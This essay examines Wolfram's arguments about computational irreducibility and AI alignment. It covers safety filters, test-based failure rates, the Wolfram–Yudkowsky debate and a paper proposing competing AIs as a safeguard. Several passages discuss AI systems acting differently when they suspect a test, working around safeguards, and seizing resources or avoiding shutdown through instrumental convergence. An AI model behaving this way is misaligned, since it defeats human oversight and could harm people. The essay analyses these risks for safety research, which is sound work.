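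The files also stay safe if the AI behind the filter keeps rewriting itself, as long as it can't rewrite the filter. Gumbau Mezquita lists this kind of protection, called shielding, among the practical options. Another is proof-carrying code, where the AI must supply a formal proof that an action is safe before taking it. Both prevent some harmless actions, so he sees a trade-off between safety and generality much like Wolfram's. He also says his theorems don't show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

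*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents a similar choice between limiting capability, accepting unverified risk and finding new methods. It argues, among other things, that verifying safety is computationally intractable in the worst case. This argument also assumes a very flexible AI and a checker that must handle whatever the AI has learned, so it does not rule out simple safeguards around the AI.

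### Predicting at a coarser grain

An irreducible system can also have predictable features that, unlike a filter, nobody added on purpose. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for such features in the 256 simplest cellular automata. Using a method they call coarse-graining, they grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for an automaton that would correctly predict these coarser cells.

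Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. We can group its cells into blocks of three and count a block as black only if all three cells are black. The blocks follow Rule 128, updating once every three steps. Under Rule 128, a cell is black at the next update only if it and both its neighbours are black now. A solid black region therefore loses one block from each end every three steps. If it starts 101 blocks wide, it will be gone by step 153, which we can work out without simulating the pattern around it.

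Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, although the result wasn't always simpler than the original. They could not coarse-grain the other 16, including Rule 30. Their method was too slow for large blocks. Using a faster method, Song and Grochow found 56 more coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells (*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, 2020).

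Rule 110 is the most useful case for AI safety. It is universal, and Israeli and Goldenfeld count it as irreducible, although others regard its irreducibility as unproven. They found that the pattern 01010 can appear in its starting row but never afterwards. Five neighbouring cells depend only on seven cells in the row before, so checking 128 cases confirms this. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the prediction trivial, and it does reveal very little about how Rule 110 behaves. But a safety guarantee is also a prediction that a system will never do a certain thing, however long it runs and whatever else it computes.

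The predictable features may not be the ones that matter, as with any pocket of reducibility. Finding predictable features in large language models will also take a better understanding of how these models work. In a January livestream, Wolfram (2026) said that progress on that understanding "has not been fast".

### Measured failure rates

Developers who can't prove that a model is safe can still measure how often it misbehaves. For example, a developer could give a model 1,000 tasks in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from everything else, and count the tasks in which the model uses files from outside it. If an older model did this in 400 tasks and a new one does it in 30, the developer has made a large improvement without being able to predict any single run.

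For many purposes a low failure rate is enough, and people rely on such rates for medicines and for human employees. But very low rates are hard to establish. If a model passes all of a large number of independent tests, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below three divided by the number of tests. Showing that it fails less than once in a million runs would take about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, but no one could have included an event like the one in Wolfram's example, where an AI is in charge of important systems when an unprecedented earthquake strikes.

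This is harder if a model behaves differently when it appears to be in a test. Language models' output during tests sometimes mentions that they may be being tested. If the new model in the example stayed inside the sandbox partly because it appeared to be in a test, it would break out more often than 30 times in 1,000 in real use.

Gumbau Mezquita describes the extreme case, a series of programs that each behave correctly on every test used so far and wrongly on everything else. These programs are very simple, since each needs only a list of the tests and a default action. Anyone who read the code would see the problem. So tests can mislead even when a program has no irreducibility at all. Inspecting a model's workings would help with this in a way that running more tests would not.

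### Whether good behaviour has a definition

Walker asked Wolfram whether irreducibility implies that a mathematical definition of alignment is impossible. Wolfram said yes, but the main reason he gave was that people disagree about values. The simplest definition would be that AIs should behave like people. Most people would reject that because people often behave badly. They would prefer AIs to be what people aspire to be. But aspirations differ between people and cultures, and he thinks there is no mathematical way to choose between them.

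This would be true even if every process had a shortcut. His essay gives the example of a decision that is really good for 99 percent of people and really bad for 1 percent. People might disagree about it even if they could foresee every consequence. Irreducibility doesn't prevent exact definitions either. The statement "The centre column of Rule 30 never becomes periodic" is exact, although nobody knows whether it is true. If people agreed on what they wanted from AI, they could write it down, and irreducibility would only make it hard to work out the consequences.

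Wolfram also argues that ethical questions, unlike scientific ones, can't be separated from everything around them. He imagines having to kill either three giraffes or eighteen llamas, and says a full answer would involve the religious beliefs of people who live with giraffes and the supply chain for llama wool. A commenter on *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* replied that engineers and social scientists also deal with countless variables but can still estimate the expected value of each option. This is a good answer to the worry about unpredictability, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about values, because an expected value depends on how much weight each outcome gets.

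### A constitution, a menu and "promptocracy"

Wolfram still thinks people should write down what they want. In the essay, he proposes an AI constitution written mainly in computational language, so that people can read what they are specifying. He accepts that some terms would stay fuzzy. He would define those by examples and let neural networks handle the cases in between. Different groups could adopt different constitutions.

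In the interview he suggested a menu of a couple of hundred principles, such as "An AI must always have an owner", from which people could choose some and not others. He expected this to cause trouble too, and pictured protesters a few years later with placards against one of the principles.

The TED talk adds the idea of a "promptocracy", in which people write prompts instead of just voting. The essay describes a similar system, where an AI reads everyone's stated preferences and works out what to do. Wolfram concedes that people would still have to supply the principles for weighing one person's preferences against another's.

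One LessWrong commenter agreed with Wolfram's diagnosis but objected that he then proposes the kind of framework he has just condemned. Wolfram had told Walker that no set of principles would be enough to constrain AIs as people want. The objection is only partly fair, because a menu can help people state their choices even if it can't prevent surprises. But the objection does apply to the constitution if AIs run everything under it without human involvement. Wolfram points out that people can patch human laws when they turn out badly, but couldn't do so under such a system. That is a good reason for people to keep the power to amend the constitution.

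Another commenter asked how anyone would guarantee that an AI follows the principles, and Wolfram's proposals don't answer this. Ordinary software could enforce some of them. A data centre's software could block any AI without a registered owner, just as the filter blocks deletions, and engineers could prove that the software works as intended. "An AI must always do what its owner tells it to do" is harder to enforce, because owners give instructions in everyday language and the AI has to interpret them. Writing that principle in computational language wouldn't make an AI follow it. Compliance would depend mostly on the AI's training, and developers would have to test how often it obeyed.

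## Whether one AI could dominate, and whether people could live alongside AIs

In his March 2023 essay, Wolfram considers whether AIs could improve themselves until one "apex intelligence" dominates everything else. He argues that computational irreducibility prevents this, because some possible computational system will exceed any achievement anyone names. He concludes that no system can be best at everything, so there will be an ecosystem of AIs with no single winner.

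### A better program somewhere

Wolfram's example is about programs that eventually halt. For any limit on running time, some program will run longer and then halt. If the limit is a million steps, a program that counts to a million and one before stopping will exceed it.

He presents the general claim as a core result of metabiology, a young field that models evolution as random changes to programs. The claim is false as he states it, because some achievements can't be surpassed. For example, no program can play noughts and crosses better than one that already plays perfectly.

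Running time before halting has no upper limit, but only because programs can be as large as we like. For example, an online collaboration proved in 2024 that a Turing machine with two symbols and five states, started on a blank tape, can run for at most 47,176,870 steps before halting. AIs also run on hardware of limited size.

The bigger problem is that Wolfram's argument is about all possible programs, but only programs that exist can dominate. Any finite list of whole numbers has a largest entry, even though there is no largest whole number. Similarly, one of the AIs running today could be far ahead of the others even though better programs are possible. The leading AI might also be the first to find a better program, or might stop anyone else from running it.

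An AI could dominate without being best at everything. Cheetahs run faster than people and dogs have a better sense of smell, but people decide how much land cheetahs get and which dogs breed. An AI that surpassed everyone at research, persuasion and making money could have similar power over people, even if it did many other tasks badly. Computational equivalence doesn't prevent this, because systems that can compute the same things may do so at very different speeds.

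Wolfram makes the same argument about evolution. He says there can be no "ultimate winning organism" because there will always be more possible organisms to explore. But most species that ever lived have gone extinct, even without a final winner.

### The short term, and what an equilibrium could look like

Wolfram says an ecosystem of AIs may be the final outcome, but something else could happen first. He thinks the current tendency to centralise AI risks making its behaviour less stable than it would be among many AIs in equilibrium. AIs that learn from people might also inherit a "drive to win", perhaps against us. He hopes an AI constitution could hold this in check until the AIs reach their own equilibrium.

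Wolfram expects a temporary period of centralisation. This is a large concession, because if one AI took lasting control during that period, the ecosystem might never form. He doesn't say how long the period will last, and irreducibility gives no reason to think that people would get through it safely.

An equilibrium could also be bad for people. Suppose AIs run many competing companies that all want land and electricity for data centres. Companies that outbid farmers for land grow faster than those that leave farmland alone, so over time they end up with most of the land. Food then becomes scarce even though no single AI dominates. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *AI 90 The Wall* (2024) that competition can lead to "equilibria where everyone dies". Shapira (2026), in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, claims that the equilibrium would be lethal even if superintelligent AIs were aligned.

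Human companies compete for land too, and planning laws stop them from building on all of it. The same laws could protect farmland from companies run by AIs, as long as people could still pass and enforce them.

### AIs as a force of nature

If AIs come to run much of the world, Wolfram expects living with them to be like living with nature. He thinks we won't be able to fully predict them, just as we can't fully predict the weather, and that there might be "some strange AI analog of a hurricane or an ice age". We could still discover some large-scale regularities in their behaviour, perhaps closer to psychology than to physics. Beyond that, he says, we would have to build our civilisation so that the surprises "don't fundamentally matter".

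Wolfram expects AIs to be more unpredictable for us than nature is. People and their ancestors have been co-evolving with nature for billions of years, and our senses and ways of thinking make use of its pockets of reducibility, but we have had no such time with AIs. He thinks coping with this may depend less on new science than on how we arrange our lives around AIs.

The caveat matters in practice. Engineers who design a flood wall can use decades of river levels to estimate how high the water will rise once in a century, and build higher than that. Nobody has such records for powerful AIs, and records of older models may be of little use for predicting how new ones will behave.

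Weather also doesn't pursue goals. If a town raises its flood wall, the next storm won't change course to get around it, but an AI with a goal may look for a way around a safeguard. Bacteria are a closer comparison for such an AI, because they evolve resistance to antibiotics and people have to keep developing new drugs. This comparison is less comforting, since resistance usually takes years to spread, while an AI could try a new approach within seconds.

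Wolfram accepts that nature could wipe us out. He feels that nature is close enough to some kind of equilibrium that nothing too dramatic will happen, but recognises that AIs are new and may be different.

### The debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He and Wolfram discussed this for more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in November 2024. According to the description of the episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky mainly cited the difficulty of alignment and the chance that AIs will develop goals that diverge from human values. Wolfram acknowledged possible risks but questioned whether AIs would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears.

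Yudkowsky has long argued that we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Someone playing against a top chess program can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the program, but they can be almost certain that they will lose. Irreducibility doesn't rule out this kind of prediction, which concerns a coarse feature of a complicated process, like when the black region in Rule 146 will disappear. A commenter on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's LessWrong post, complained that Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility even though Yudkowsky's argument didn't seem to depend on it.

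However, we can predict the result of the chess game only because we know that the program is trying to win, and nobody knows what a future AI will be trying to do. Yudkowsky's answer relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals require some of the same steps. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and an AI can't reach any goal if someone has switched it off.

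Listeners tested this idea on one of Yudkowsky's examples, in which an AI has to copy a strawberry cell by cell. One commenter reasoned that this would take decades of technological development, and that a nuclear war might destroy civilisation before the AI had finished. The commenter thought the AI would have to rule out nuclear war to be confident of success, and that doing so reliably would take about as much power as taking over the world. The post's writer replied that disabling the weapons would be easier than a takeover. The commenter answered that governments could repair the weapons or build new ones, so the AI would have to keep control of the world's uranium.

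The writer still didn't see why a useful AI would "go that hard", which is the central question. An AI that stops once it has a 95 percent chance of making the strawberry has much less reason to take over than one that keeps trying to raise the chance. We can use instrumental convergence to explain what the second AI would do, but not to predict which of the two training will produce.

### What it means for an AI to want something

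Wolfram spent much of the conversation on the meaning of words such as "goal" and "want". Mowshowitz, who didn't listen to the debate, quotes a listener's live notes in *AI 90 The Wall* and lists "does water want to fall down" among Wolfram's questions.

It is reasonable to say that a system has a goal if it can get around obstacles on its way to the same result, and the description becomes more useful the more kinds of obstacle it can get around. Water runs downhill, but it stays in any hollow it reaches, even when a short climb would let it run much further down. A chess program, however, will give up its queen if that leads to checkmate ten moves later. This test doesn't require deciding whether the system has feelings or desires. Wolfram's own earlier standard, which prefers whichever description is simpler, gives much the same answer.

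According to the LessWrong post, Wolfram also argued that an AI might understand physics in a way that was alien to us but just as valid, though it would still appear to us to follow our physics. The writer thought this undercut Wolfram's point, because people could then use their own physics to work out whether the AI would kill them.

According to the writer, Wolfram eventually accepted, for the sake of argument, that an AI would probably have at least one goal that nobody intended. He then asked whether an arbitrary goal is lethal on average, and doubted that it is. He compared possible goals to possible mollusc shells, which come in a great many shapes, each of which ends up with some role in its environment.

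The comparison with mollusc shells leaves out the effect on others. One mollusc's shell makes little difference to the rest of the sea, but an AI pursuing a goal on a large scale uses land, energy and materials that people also need. Even if AIs were harmless on average, a single powerful one with a lethal goal could still do serious harm.

According to the live notes, Wolfram said that if you let computation do what it does, most of the results will be things people don't care about, just as in nature. He has used the same idea to argue that people must supply the goals. The remark brings him close to Yudkowsky, who fears that a powerful AI will turn the world into something people don't care about, and that people won't survive the change.

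### How listeners judged the debate

Most of the criticism in the LessWrong discussion was of Wolfram. The post's writer found the first hour very frustrating because Wolfram kept raising points Yudkowsky had written about at length years before. One commenter called Wolfram "deliberately obtuse" and recalled Yudkowsky comparing the conversation to warning someone about a forest fire and being asked to define fire.

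Commenters criticized Yudkowsky too, saying that he spent too long on contrived examples and often failed to persuade people who didn't already know his ideas. The post's writer, who expects AI to kill everyone, still couldn't explain why Yudkowsky thinks building a safe AI is so hard. A listener who replied to Mowshowitz defended Wolfram's questions, saying that scientists learn something new by picking at every detail. The two men had found common ground by the fourth hour, according to *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a post on the blog New Savanna.

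Yudkowsky called it "a fine conversation" and was glad to have explained what it means to say that a system is trying to reach a goal. He said he would like to have the same conversation with a scientist who took it for granted that the possible death of everyone on Earth was a "Big Deal".

The complaints about Wolfram's preparation are fair, but his questions about goals were relevant, because much of the two men's disagreement is about whether a trained AI will pursue a goal hard enough to be dangerous. His questions about physics were much less useful.

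### Wolfram's view since the debate

MIRI reported in its February 2025 newsletter that Wolfram ended the debate not yet convinced that AI would cause human extinction, but considered himself "convincible". One LessWrong commenter gave a 20 percent chance that within 18 months Wolfram would publicly oppose ambitious frontier AI research, and a 6 percent chance that he would become more optimistic.

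In a question-and-answer session in March 2026, Wolfram described AI as another round of automation. When machines took over much of the farm work, he said, people had time for other things and new industries grew up. He expects AI to create more choices in the same way, and people to make them. He doesn't think, for example, that AIs will decide what all the podcasts should be about. The Decoder's *GenAI is just advanced automation, not a panacea or an existential threat* covered an earlier interview with Reason magazine in which he took a similar view. The 2026 ebook of Wolfram's essay still lists the chapter "So Will It End Badly?", where he had argued for an ecosystem of AIs.

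The comparison with farming depends on people continuing to make the important choices. Farmers who used tractors still decided what to plant. Yudkowsky is concerned about AIs that would compete with people over such decisions, so the history of automation can't settle the disagreement.

### Competing AIs as a safeguard

Wolfram expects an ecosystem of AIs to form without anyone planning it, but in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) propose creating one deliberately. They argue that any AI with general intelligence must be computationally universal, and that no one can therefore completely predict or control its behaviour. They also argue that any system of rules for controlling it would have gaps, as would any system for controlling those rules, and conclude that full alignment is mathematically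 impossible.

The argument assumes that control requires complete prediction, but the disk filter works without complete prediction. The paper also relies on Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently expressive formal system contains true statements it can't prove. According to the paper, an AI that encounters such a statement must use rules of thumb or outside data, which may make its results unpredictable. But such a statement may have nothing to do with whether the AI harms people.

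As a safeguard, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose a variety of competing AIs whose goals differ from one another and overlap only partly with ours, so that misaligned but non-hostile AIs can counteract hostile ones. They call this variety "agentic neurodivergence". The safeguard doesn't depend on the impossibility proof.

To study it, they had language models debate controversial subjects, including euthanasia, free speech, the treatment of animals and the exploitation of the Earth. The models fell into two groups:

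| | Proprietary models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini, LLaMA, Mistral | Qwen, Dolphin-Phi, Wizard-Math, DeepSeek-Coder |
| Who tried to change their opinions | One human expert | Two other open models |
| Typical response | Cautious and polite, with frequent disagreement with the human | More varied, and some models often agreed with the provocateurs |
| Most distinct clusters of opinion | 5 | More than 12 |

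The paper also lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its methods, but its results cover Gemini and Mistral instead. The researchers tracked changes of opinion by measuring shifts in the meaning, emotional tone and complexity of each model's comments. They conclude that open models are more diverse, and that safety training probably narrows what proprietary models will say.

The open models faced two AI provocateurs and the proprietary models faced one human, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the type of model from the effect of the type of provocation. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that the extra provocateur probably explains some of the variety. A debate also shows only what models write. None of these models had to stop another from doing something harmful, so the results don't show whether competing AIs would restrain one another.

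### Whether the AIs would fail independently

The paper argues for safety in numbers: if AIs are independent and have unrelated goals, the probability that all of them become harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. For example, if each of five AIs has a 0.1 probability of becoming harmful, the probability that all five do so together is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a flaw in training data they all used, makes every AI fail 2 percent of the time. Each AI still fails 10 percent of the time overall, and its remaining failures are independent. The probability that all five fail together is then about 0.02, which is 2,000 times higher. Adding more AIs hardly reduces it:

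| Number of AIs | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause | At least one fails, if independent |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.020 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.020 | 0.65 |

The last column matters if one hostile AI can do terrible harm, such as releasing a dangerous virus, before the others stop it. In that case every additional AI adds to the danger, even if they are all independent. A variety of AIs is a good safeguard only if the well-behaved ones can reliably stop the others in time.

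The paper's results suggest that current models aren't independent. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say the proprietary models may be similar because of shared biases in their training data. Among the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi often agreed with the two provocateurs, which suggests that one AI's bad behaviour could spread to others.

Giving AIs different goals wouldn't guarantee independence either. If Yudkowsky is right about instrumental convergence, an AI whose goal is to make strawberries and an AI whose goal is to prove theorems could both try to seize the same power stations.

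Developers can measure part of this dependence. Suppose two models take the same 100 safety tests and each fails 10. If their failures were independent, we would expect about one test that both fail. If both failed the same six tests, using one model to guard against the other's mistakes would give much less protection than we would expect from their separate failure rates.
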